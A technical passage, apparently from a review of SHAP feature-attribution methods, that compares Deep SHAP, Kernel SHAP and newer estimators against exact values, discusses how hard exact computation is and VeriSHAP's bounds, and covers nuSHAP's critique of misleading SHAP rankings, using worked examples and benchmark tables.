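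The same analysis suggested why a second design performed worse. That network predicted logical bit-flip and phase-flip errors at once. Its bit-flip output showed correlations that make sense only for phase flips, so it had apparently mixed up the two tasks.

Exact SHAP values were infeasible to compute for these networks, which process many rounds of measurements. Each round produces 12 bits, so three rounds give 36 bits and about 69 billion coalitions. Bödeker and colleagues therefore tested Deep SHAP on a smaller decoder without the main networks' memory units. It took two rounds of three parity bits and three flag bits as input, for a total of 12 bits and 4,096 coalitions. They calculated SHAP values for 14,000 validation points both exactly and with Deep SHAP, using the same 1,000 training samples to estimate the reference values for both.

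The two correlation matrices had similar patterns, but Deep SHAP seemed to give more credit to the hook-error combinations. Bödeker and colleagues accepted the approximation because these differences didn't change their interpretation of the network.

That is a reasonable conclusion for the smaller decoder. The hook-error pattern also appears in the exact values, so Deep SHAP didn't create it. But Deep SHAP's error exaggerates this pattern, which is the one being looked for, so a weak hook-error correlation in another network could be partly an artefact.

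The check is also little help in judging individual predictions. Correlations don't depend on scale, so if Deep SHAP doubled every value, the matrix would be the same. They also don't show how often Deep SHAP reverses the order of two bits, as it does in the two-unit network. Bödeker and colleagues could have measured both scaling errors and reversals from the values they had already computed.

Some of the difference may not be due to error in Deep SHAP. According to the paper, the exact calculation set each missing bit to its average value. If Deep SHAP averaged over separate background samples, as it usually does, the two methods used different value functions. Setting a bit to an average such as 0.1 also gives the network an input it was never trained on.

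The result may not carry over to the main decoders either. Their memory units multiply signals, which the smaller network doesn't do, and the check didn't cover the errors this could introduce. Bödeker and colleagues also have evidence for their main finding that doesn't depend on SHAP. They placed every possible single fault in two rounds of the circuit, and the trained decoder corrected them all, which it couldn't do without using the flags.

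### Earlier checks against exact values

Ancona and colleagues tested accuracy more directly, on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease symptoms from age, sex and 16 voice measurements. They computed exact Shapley values for 100 cases, which took 262,144 network evaluations per case because there were 18 features. They then measured the error in each method's attributions and how closely its feature ranking agreed with the exact one. The methods included DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which they treat as equivalent to Deep SHAP when the only background point is all zeros.

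Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT less accurate than their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP treats a coalition of a given size as a random draw and passes the mean and variance of each unit's value forwards through the network. It needs many more evaluations than DeepLIFT, but far fewer than the exact calculation. Ancona and colleagues describe backward-pass methods in general as fast but coarse.

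Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021), in *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*, adapted the idea to networks that combine medical measurements with the shape of a brain structure. They checked their method, SVEHNN, on a network that tells the letter X from the letter I. Each letter was a cloud of 16 points, which allowed them to compute exact values for 100 clouds. They didn't test Deep SHAP, but their results show how accuracy depends on the number of evaluations:

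| Method | Network evaluations | Mean squared error | Rank correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 65,538 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley sampling | 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.95 |
| Shapley sampling | 512 | 0.034 | 0.54 |
| SVEHNN | 512 | 0.044 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion | 17 | 16.1 | 0.32 |

At 512 evaluations, SVEHNN ranked the points better than sampling did, but its mean squared error was larger. An analyst might therefore choose SVEHNN to rank the points and sampling to estimate the size of each contribution. The Steane study did not report ranking quality or mean squared error.

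Pölsterl and colleagues then applied SVEHNN to Alzheimer's diagnosis, with 1,024 points for each patient's hippocampus, too many to compute exact Shapley values. They also used a different background, replacing a missing point with a matching point on a common outer surface, whereas the letter test moved it to the origin. The good results for 16 points are therefore only indirect evidence that the medical explanations are accurate.

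### Averaging over runs and networks

Deep SHAP attributions can change with the random choice of background sample and with the random starting weights used to train the network. García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026) tried to average out both effects in *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*. Their networks use a set of measurements to classify the entanglement, a kind of quantum link, between two or three qubits. Two qubits have 15 informative measurements, and three have 63.

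For each network, they ran the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP several times, drawing new cases and background data each time, and averaged the results. They then repeated this for independently trained networks and averaged each measurement's rank.

The importance rankings still varied widely from one network to another after averaging over runs. In two networks that García-Velo and colleagues picked to show the contrast, one measurement ranked third of 15 in the first network and last in the second.

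For two qubits in a pure state (one without random noise), three measurements on one of the qubits are enough to tell whether the pair is entangled, so the rankings can be compared with a known answer. The sum of the three squared average results is below 1 if the pair is entangled and exactly 1 if it isn't. García-Velo and colleagues removed measurements one at a time, starting with the least important, and trained a new network at each step. Accuracy dropped sharply when about four measurements remained under one network's ranking, and when three remained under the combined ranking. When they kept the three sufficient measurements until last, accuracy held up until only two were left. The combined ranking was useful, but it hadn't identified the sufficient set.

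Deep SHAP's approximation needn't be the reason. The measurements of a pure state overlap heavily, and any five chosen at random from the 15 gave an accuracy of around 93% or more. A network can therefore rely on many measurements at once, and exact SHAP values would show this too. SHAP values describe which measurements the network uses, and these may be more than the task requires.

Averaging over runs also can't remove the error shown in the two-unit example. Deep SHAP replaces the same bends with the same slopes whenever the case and background point are the same, so repeated runs reduce only the variation from sampling. Averaging over networks instead shows which measurements such networks tend to use, and the result may not describe any one of them.

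### When Kernel SHAP is the better choice

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that estimators that work for any model are flexible but random, while those for one type of model are much faster. Speed hardly matters for a neural network with few features. With one background point, computing exact Shapley values for the 12-bit decoder takes only 4,096 evaluations per prediction, so an analyst could skip Deep SHAP.

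Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, measured the average difference from exact values for both methods. These are the results for their deeper networks, with Kernel SHAP at its default setting:

| Dataset | Features | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 16 | 3.71 | 0.0003 |
| Yeast | 8 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.120 | 0.004 |

Kernel SHAP has no error on the yeast data because its default setting covers all the coalitions of eight features. The size of Deep SHAP's errors may not be typical, since Wang and colleagues built these networks from unusual modules that compute Shapley values internally. But on untrained versions of the deeper networks, Kernel SHAP's default setting gave enormous errors, while Deep SHAP was almost exact. Kernel SHAP's errors disappeared when Wang and colleagues increased the number of samples.

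The comparison is closer with more features. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* tested a 60-feature model in which a neural network feeds a set of decision trees. The test set every feature to its mean, then restored the real values in order of importance. The model's performance recovered slightly faster with Deep SHAP's ranking than with the ranking from Kernel SHAP, which used 2,000 samples. The paper suggests that random noise made Kernel SHAP's ranking worse, but it didn't compare either method with exact SHAP values.

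Kernel SHAP may not be the best sampling method for images. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Ancona and colleagues found it less accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations. They computed reference values for 50 images by permutation sampling, which took about six million evaluations and four hours. An analyst with thousands of images could use Deep SHAP on all of them and run a long sampling calculation on a few dozen to see how often the rankings differ.

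## Exact values for neural networks, and how far the estimates are off

To measure the error in a SHAP estimate, an analyst needs the exact value. For some models, the analyst can compute it without evaluating every coalition. For neural networks, complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no such shortcut works in every case.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

The class #P ("sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as counting how many selections from a pile of items stay under a weight limit. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also imply P = NP.

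Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that exact SHAP values are #P-hard to compute for networks of sigmoid units, even if all the features are independent. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas a ReLU has a bend. By local accuracy, a model's average output equals its prediction minus the sum of the SHAP values. Computing the SHAP values is therefore at least as hard as computing that average, which can encode a count.

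A ReLU network with two hidden units is enough to see this. Let the features be 0 or 1, and let

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(s-7) - \text{ReLU}(s-8), \qquad s = 3x_1 + 5x_2 + 6x_3 .$$

The output is 1 if $s$ is at least 8 and 0 otherwise. With all eight possible inputs as background data, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/6 at (1, 1, 1). The average output is therefore 1 − 3/6 = 1/2, so $s$ is at least 8 for four of the eight inputs. This count is easy to check by hand, but with many features and large weights it is #P-hard, and a fast method for computing SHAP values would solve it.

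Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove the converse, that anyone who can compute average outputs quickly can compute SHAP values quickly. Suppose each of $n$ independent features takes its value from the case under explanation with probability $z/(1+z)$, and a random value otherwise. A particular coalition $S$ then supplies the known features with probability $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$, so the average output $E_z$ satisfies

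$$(1+z)^n E_z = \sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k V_k ,$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of size $k$. Computing $E_z$ for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives enough equations to solve for every $V_k$. The Shapley formula gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight, so it needs only these sums, once with the feature of interest known and once with it absent. This is why linear models and decision trees, whose averages are easy to compute, also have easy SHAP values when features are independent.

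The counting argument doesn't cover a single background point, because the output with no features known then takes only one evaluation. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for several kinds of neural network, computing exact SHAP values is intractable even in that case. With the basic value function, it gives fast exact algorithms for linear models, single decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, but not for ensembles that classify by a vote. Conditional value functions, which avoid implausible combinations of features, make the problem NP-hard even for a linear model or a single tree when the feature distribution is that of a dataset.

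### Nearest neighbours, and a misleading name

Neither paper lists kNN among its models, but the theorem about average outputs applies to any model with a finite set of feature values. Take a classifier with $k = 1$, a positive training point at (1.25, 1.85, 2) and a negative one at (−0.25, −0.65, −1). The squared distance to the negative point minus the squared distance to the positive one is

$$3x_1 + 5x_2 + 6x_3 - 7.5 ,$$

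so on the eight yes-or-no inputs this classifier makes the same predictions as the two-unit network. Two training points can represent any such weighted sum and threshold. Exact SHAP values for the features of a kNN model are therefore #P-hard in general as well. This is a statement about the worst case. It doesn't rule out fast methods for particular datasets.

A search for a fast exact method will probably turn up "KNN-Shapley", which usually assigns values to training points, not features. The players are the rows of the training set, and the payoff measures how well a classifier trained on a subset of those rows predicts. This use is called data valuation, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* lists nearest-neighbour methods for it among the exact algorithms that exploit a model's structure.

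The six-point classifier illustrates the difference. Suppose the payoff for a set of training points is the number of positive points among the three nearest to the query (1, 1, 1), divided by 3. Points A, B and C are positive and closer to the query than D, E and F, so each adds 1/3 to any set it joins, and the other three add nothing. The data values are therefore 1/3 each for A, B and C and 0 each for D, E and F, whereas the SHAP values of the three features were 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. Both sets of values sum to 1, but neither can be derived from the other.

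### Bounds on whole groups of coalitions

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that can compute exact SHAP values for a neural network without evaluating every coalition. It uses methods from neural network verification, which prove statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

The two-unit network from the previous section, with ten more features, shows how this can save work:

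$$f = \text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1) + \text{ReLU}(0.8b) + \text{ReLU}(0.5c_1 + \dots + 0.5c_{10}) .$$

Every feature is 1 in the case under explanation and 0 in the background. Feature $a$ can join $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ coalitions of the other features. The calculation for $a$ goes as follows:

1. Put all 2,048 coalitions in one group. If $a$ is known, the first unit outputs $1 + b$, and if $a$ is absent, it outputs 0. The other two units don't involve $a$, so they cancel. The contribution of $a$ is therefore between 1 and 2 for every coalition in the group, and so is its SHAP value.
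2. Split the group by whether $b$ is known. Without $b$, the contribution is 1 for all 1,024 coalitions. With $b$, it is 2 for all 1,024.
3. Weight the two groups equally, because $b$ is as likely to come before $a$ as after it in a random order. The SHAP value is exactly 1.5.

In general, a group fixes the status of $s$ features, of which $r$ are known, and leaves the others open. Its total Shapley weight is the probability that, of those $s$ features, exactly the $r$ known ones come before feature $i$. If $\underline{\Delta}_G$ and $\overline{\Delta}_G$ are the lower and upper bounds on the feature's contribution in group $G$, then

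$$\sum_G \Lambda_G\,\underline{\Delta}_G \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_G \Lambda_G\,\overline{\Delta}_G , \qquad \Lambda_G = \frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!} .$$

VeriSHAP keeps splitting the groups that add most to the gap between the two sides. The gap eventually closes because splitting can continue until each group contains a single coalition, but in the worst case this takes as long as enumerating every coalition.

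To find the bounds, VeriSHAP lets each open feature take any value between its background value and its actual value, then calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. The simplest version tracks only these two numbers per unit. In the example, it would treat the second and third units as if they could be high when $a$ is known and low when it is absent, so the first bounds on the contribution of $a$ would be −4.8 and 7.8. VeriSHAP's preferred method tracks linear functions instead, which usually gives tighter bounds.

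To explain all features at once, the program bounds the network's output rather than each feature's contribution. It can then use the same groups of coalitions for every feature, but it can stop splitting a group only when every coalition in it gives the same output. In the 12-feature example, this version would have to keep splitting, because the output rises with each $c_j$.

### An easy image and some harder tables

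Boetius and colleagues first tested VeriSHAP on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They divided an image of a 2 into 64 patches and explained the network's score for the digit 4, using an all-zero image as the background. The 64 patches form more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, yet the program's bounds already showed the main pattern after 25 seconds, and it had exact values after 34 seconds.

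The program was so quick because it could prove that the output was constant across large numbers of coalitions. Blank patches probably helped. Digits in this dataset sit in the middle of a black frame, so many patches are the same in the image and in the background, and switching them on or off changes nothing. The coalitions may therefore produce far fewer than $10^{19}$ distinct inputs.

The tests on tabular data are more informative. Boetius and colleagues explained ten predictions per dataset with 100 background points, and compared VeriSHAP with the SHAP library's routine for full enumeration. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means each exact SHAP value is guaranteed to differ from the midpoint of its bounds by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or hit the ten-minute limit.

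| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
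| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

VeriSHAP computed exact values with up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, about 34 million, while enumeration stopped at $2^{20}$ because it ran out of memory. Processing the coalitions in batches could avoid that problem. If enumeration's time doubled with each added feature, from 9 seconds at 20 features, it would take about 36 seconds at 22 and five minutes at 25. These times are close to VeriSHAP's, so its lead is smaller than the coalition counts suggest, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ in size.

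The bounds for larger problems are a clearer advance, since nobody can enumerate $2^{60}$ coalitions. But 10% is a loose standard for 60 features. If the base value is near zero, the average SHAP value is about 1.7% of the output, so an uncertainty of 10% in either direction is too large to rank most of the features. On one Sonar prediction, the uncertainty fell to a more useful 1.13% after 400 seconds.

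VeriSHAP couldn't reach even the 10% standard on three other datasets: Hepatitis C (28 features), Lung Cancer (56) and Online News (58). The difficulty comes from how much the output varies within groups of coalitions, not from the number of features or the size of the network. The Hepatitis C network had two layers of eight units, as did the Steel network, which VeriSHAP bounded in 37 seconds. The width of the first bounds is a good early sign of difficulty, because it correlated strongly (0.96 on logarithmic scales) with the number of groups the program eventually needed.

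The tabular networks in the main comparison were small, with at most three layers of 64 units. On the Mushroom data, running time rose only in proportion to the number of fitted weights, up to a single layer of 32,768 units, but most of these networks had probably learned similar functions. Exact values took 25 seconds to compute for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network, whose smooth curves have no straight pieces for the linear bounds to match.

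### Kernel SHAP and its successors against exact values

Boetius and colleagues used exact values to measure the errors of estimators on networks that had previously been too large for such a check. They ran each estimator 100 times, with the average of the data as the only background point. Leverage SHAP, a newer relative of Kernel SHAP, had lower mean squared errors than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems.

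Tree MSR was less predictable, doing well on some datasets and badly on others. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled coalitions, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and corrects them for the trees' errors. Many earlier benchmarks tested it on tree-based models, because exact Shapley values for those models take little compute. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that this gives Tree MSR a built-in advantage, which may not carry over to neural networks.

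Kernel SHAP and Tree MSR both ran out of memory before matching VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single run of either also doesn't show how large its error is. On the Mushroom data, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP at the largest feasible sample size took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25. This comparison overstates Kernel SHAP's disadvantage, since ten runs would show the spread of the estimates well enough and take about 35 seconds.

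#### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee's advice to sample coalitions in complementary pairs now has a general explanation. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves that Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(\bar S)$, where $\bar S$ contains all the features missing from $S$. For three features, write $D_i$ for the output with only feature $i$ known minus the output with only the other two known. Then

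$$\phi_1 = \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing) + D_1}{3} - \frac{D_2 + D_3}{6} .$$

In the six-point example, $D_1$ is 1/3 and the other two are −1/3, so $\phi_1 = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9$, as before. If the outputs for {1} and {2,3} both rose by 0.2, the differences and the SHAP values would stay the same. An estimator that samples {1} without {2,3} can wrongly count this shared part as a contribution, but sampling both removes it.

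Paired Kernel SHAP needs fewer evaluations than the equivalent regression of Fumagalli and colleagues, which has a term for every pair of features. With 60 features, that regression has 1,770 of these terms and needs more than 1,800 evaluations, while paired Kernel SHAP can run with as few as 61. Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independently chosen coalitions, but it did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset tested in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*.

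#### Sampling all sizes equally

Leverage SHAP uses the same regression as Kernel SHAP but samples coalitions differently. With ten features, about 20% of Kernel SHAP's samples contain a single feature and 7% contain five. Leverage SHAP gives each coalition size from one to nine the same share, 11%.

Leverage SHAP is named after leverage, a statistical measure of how strongly one data point can pull a regression towards itself. Sampling coalitions by leverage guarantees that the fit is very likely to be nearly as good as the fit to all coalitions, as long as the number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of features. On a language network that judges the sentiment of 14-word film-review excerpts, Leverage SHAP's mean squared error was about one-eighth that of permutation sampling after 1,440 evaluations.

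#### Fitting interactions

PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, replaces Kernel SHAP's sum of separate contributions with a polynomial that has extra terms for groups of features. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among the members. In the six-point classifier, the coefficients are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for the single features, −1/3 for each pair and 2/3 for all three together. Feature 1 gets

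$$\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac59 .$$

Here the polynomial reproduces the classifier exactly. For larger models, PolySHAP fits only the smaller groups of features, and even these soon become too many, since 60 features form 34,220 groups of three.

OddSHAP, the estimator proposed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, writes the value function as a weighted sum of terms, one per group of features. Each term is +1 or −1 depending on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of the group's members. Swapping a coalition for its complement flips a term's sign only if the group has an odd number of members, so even-sized groups can't affect the Shapley values. OddSHAP uses decision trees to find the odd-sized groups that seem to matter and fits a regression to their terms. With 10,000 samples, its mean squared error was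 at least six times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the datasets in the main comparison, and 62 times lower on one of them.

The next table gives mean squared errors, in millionths, from the same benchmark with about 100 evaluations per feature (76 for the cancer data). The models' outputs are on different scales, so the errors can only be compared within a column.

| Estimator | Language network, 14 words | Image network, 16 patches | Real estate trees, 15 features | Cancer trees, 30 features |
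|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 120 | 5,300 | 110 |
| Leverage SHAP | 77 | 35 | 340 | 32 |
| PolySHAP, groups up to three | 80 | 38 | 0.32 | 40 |
| Tree MSR | 31 | 10 | 13 | 300 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 13 | 0.51 | 4.2 |

PolySHAP reduces the error a thousandfold on the real estate trees but not at all on the two networks. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* reports that interactions among five or more features are largely negligible in the tree models but common in the networks. Terms for groups of three features therefore miss much of what the networks do. Tree MSR has the lowest error on both networks, although its results are uneven on the tabular networks of Boetius and colleagues. An analyst can't choose an estimator for a neural network based on how it performs on trees, and it isn't safe to choose one based on how it performs on a single other network.

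#### Letting earlier answers guide the next evaluation

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose each pair of coalitions, whereas the estimators above fix how they sample before any coalition is evaluated. The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outputs of untested coalitions and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The fitted model implies a probability distribution for the SHAP values, and the method next evaluates the pair expected to narrow that distribution the most.

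Across 14 models with up to 111 features, ShapleyOG matched OddSHAP's accuracy with, at best, about half the evaluations. It was 233 to 1,634 times faster than its predecessor, ShaplEIG, which needed up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations. ShapleyOG's calculations between evaluations take time, so it saves time over OddSHAP only when the model is slow. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner at 0.01 seconds per evaluation, but ShapleyOG was faster at 0.1 seconds or more.

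Unlike a single run of Kernel SHAP, a single run of ShapleyOG also estimates the uncertainty of its results. That estimate depends on how well the Gaussian process describes the model. The main experiments measure accuracy and running time, but not how often the exact value falls inside the stated range.

### Enumerate if possible, otherwise repeat

For a model with few features, the simplest solution is to compute the SHAP values exactly. With 15 features and 100 background points, this takes about 3.3 million evaluations per prediction, which is practical for a small network on a graphics card. Grouping features can make exact computation feasible for larger models. An image of 784 pixels has far too many coalitions to evaluate, but dividing it into 16 patches reduces the number to 65,536. The SHAP values then describe whole patches and don't show which pixels within a patch matter.

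With more features, an analyst can run the estimator ten times with different random seeds, keeping the background data fixed, and report the average and the spread. Suppose two features average 0.30 and 0.27, and each estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, about one run in seven will put the features in the wrong order. The errors may well be correlated, because the estimates have to add up to a fixed total, so it is safer to calculate the difference between the two features in each run and measure how much it varies.

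Repeated runs don't reveal systematic errors such as those of Deep SHAP. To catch these, an analyst can compute exact values for a few predictions, by enumeration or with VeriSHAP, and compare them with the estimates for those predictions, using the same background data for both.

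## SHAP rankings against logical relevance in a nearest-neighbour model and an image network

SHAP values can mislead even when they are computed exactly, without estimation error, according to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They construct models in which the only feature that determines a prediction has a SHAP value of zero, while other features have nonzero values. They blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula, and they want the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP to be reassessed.

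### What makes a feature relevant

Létoffé and colleagues base their standard on sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They call a set of scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets 0.

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with four binary features. The output is 1 if any feature is 1, and the case to be explained is (0, 0, 0, 1). Feature 4 alone guarantees the output, so it is relevant and the other three are not.

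With all 16 possible inputs as background data, feature 4 has a SHAP value of 0.23 and the other features have −0.06 each. These scores are misleading by the definition above, but feature 4 still ranks first, and the negative values have a clear meaning. The output is 1 for 15 of the 16 inputs but for only seven of the eight in which feature 1 is 0, so learning that feature 1 is 0 makes an output of 1 slightly less likely.

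### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

The two-feature example from Létoffé and colleagues is more damaging. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1. The input being explained is (1, 1), and the background data are the four possible inputs.

Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The coalition values are:

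| Coalition | Inputs that match the case | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 3/4 |
| {1} | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 5/4 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 |

Feature 1 raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac54\big) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12\,(1 - 1) = \tfrac14 .$$

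Compared with the background point (0, 0), feature 1 gets 1/2 and feature 2 gets 1. Compared with (0, 1), feature 1 gets −1/2 and feature 2 gets 0. The other two background points already have feature 1 at 1, so both features get 0. Feature 1 therefore has an effect in two of the four comparisons, but the two values cancel in the average.

Feature 1 gets a SHAP value of exactly 0 only when the output at (0, 0) is three times as far below 1 as the output at (0, 1) is above it. Reversing the ranking requires a weaker condition. Feature 2 gets the larger SHAP value whenever those two outputs lie on opposite sides of 1 and the one at (0, 0) is further away. Marques-Silva also makes the size of the error adjustable by replacing the two outputs with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, which leaves feature 1 at 0 and gives feature 2 a SHAP value of $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ other than 0.

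In the three-point example in the census section, a zero came from an input that never occurs in the data. Here all four inputs are equally common, so a conditional value function would give the same result. The problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output either, since Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with the same pattern.

### Explaining "same output or not"

The cancellation can happen only if the model gives some outputs above the one being explained and some below it. If a feature's value guarantees the highest possible output, such as a probability of 1, fixing that value can never lower the average output, so the feature's SHAP value can't cancel to zero in this way.

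Some of the published counterexamples avoid this limit by treating class labels as quantities. In one from Marques-Silva, a decision tree with three features assigns the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. For one case in class 1, feature 1 alone determines the class, but the SHAP values for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.08 and −0.50. Renaming classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 changes the values to 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, although the tree still makes the same distinctions. An analyst would normally explain the probability of one class instead. If the output is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, the SHAP values are 1/2, 0 and 0.

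In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose a partial remedy for any model, which is to compute SHAP values for a new output that is 1 if the prediction is the same as in the original case and 0 if it differs. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then gets 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0. They tested the remedy on six small decision trees from earlier work on SHAP's failures. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version did so in none.

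The remedy does little for a classifier whose output is already 0 or 1, since it can only change the signs of the SHAP values. Marques-Silva reports how often such classifiers have the problem across all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features, with 16 cases each. An irrelevant feature had the largest SHAP value in 1,664 of the 1,048,576 cases, or 0.16%. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most 10% of cases, though 62% of the functions had at least one such case. These rates may not hold for trained models, because most of the functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones.

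### nuSHAP: Shapley values for guarantees

The full remedy keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature gets credit only when it turns a coalition that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores.

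The scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

The scores also depend on which values the analyst allows the other features to take. In the six-point kNN example, the scores are 1, 0 and 0 if every feature must lie between 0 and 1, because feature 1 is then sufficient on its own. If features can take any value, all three are needed and each gets 1/3. SHAP values depend on the background data in much the same way.

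For a numerical output, the analyst must also decide which outputs count as the same. Suppose a difference of up to 0.5 doesn't matter in the two-feature example. Then 3/2 counts as the same as 1, feature 2 alone also guarantees the prediction, and each feature gets 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.5 for this example, but their analysis treats 3/2 as different from 1.

#### Checking guarantees on a sample

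Proving that a coalition guarantees a prediction can take too long for a complex model, and nuSHAP needs many such checks. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) therefore check a sample of inputs in *The Explanation Game*. A coalition passes if every sampled input that matches the case on the coalition's features has the same prediction as the case. They acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be for the model.

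The six-point example shows that scores computed from a sample can be far from the true scores. If the sample is the six training points and a match requires exact agreement with the query (1, 1, 1), only B matches on feature 1 and only C matches on feature 2. The model classifies both as positive, so both features pass. Feature 3 also passes, because no point matches on it and so none can contradict it. Every coalition except the empty one passes, so each feature gets 1/3. The true scores, with features ranging between 0 and 1, are 1, 0 and 0.

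### The comparison on eleven datasets

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They explained 50 randomly chosen cases from each tabular dataset and 20 digit images. To make the comparison fair, they recorded the inputs that SHAP fed to the model and used them as nuSHAP's sample. The 2026 paper repeats the results.

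They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. If $A_d$ is the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common, their settings (a persistence of 0.5 and a depth of 5) give

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{A_d}{2^{d}} .$$

Half the weight falls on the first feature. Two rankings that have the same first feature but share no other feature in the top five score 0.69, while two rankings that are identical except that their top two features are swapped score only 0.47.

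The table shows the mean overlap with SHAP features ranked by signed value and by absolute value. The last column gives the mean overlap between two random rankings, calculated from the formula.

| Dataset | Model | Features | SHAP routine | Signed | By size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | exact | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | exact | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
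| iris | decision tree | 4 | exact | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | exact | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | kNN | 42 | permutation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | kNN | 57 | permutation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | kNN | 44 | permutation | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | sampling | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | sampling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
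| dna | boosted trees | 180 | sampling | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | image network | 784 | sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

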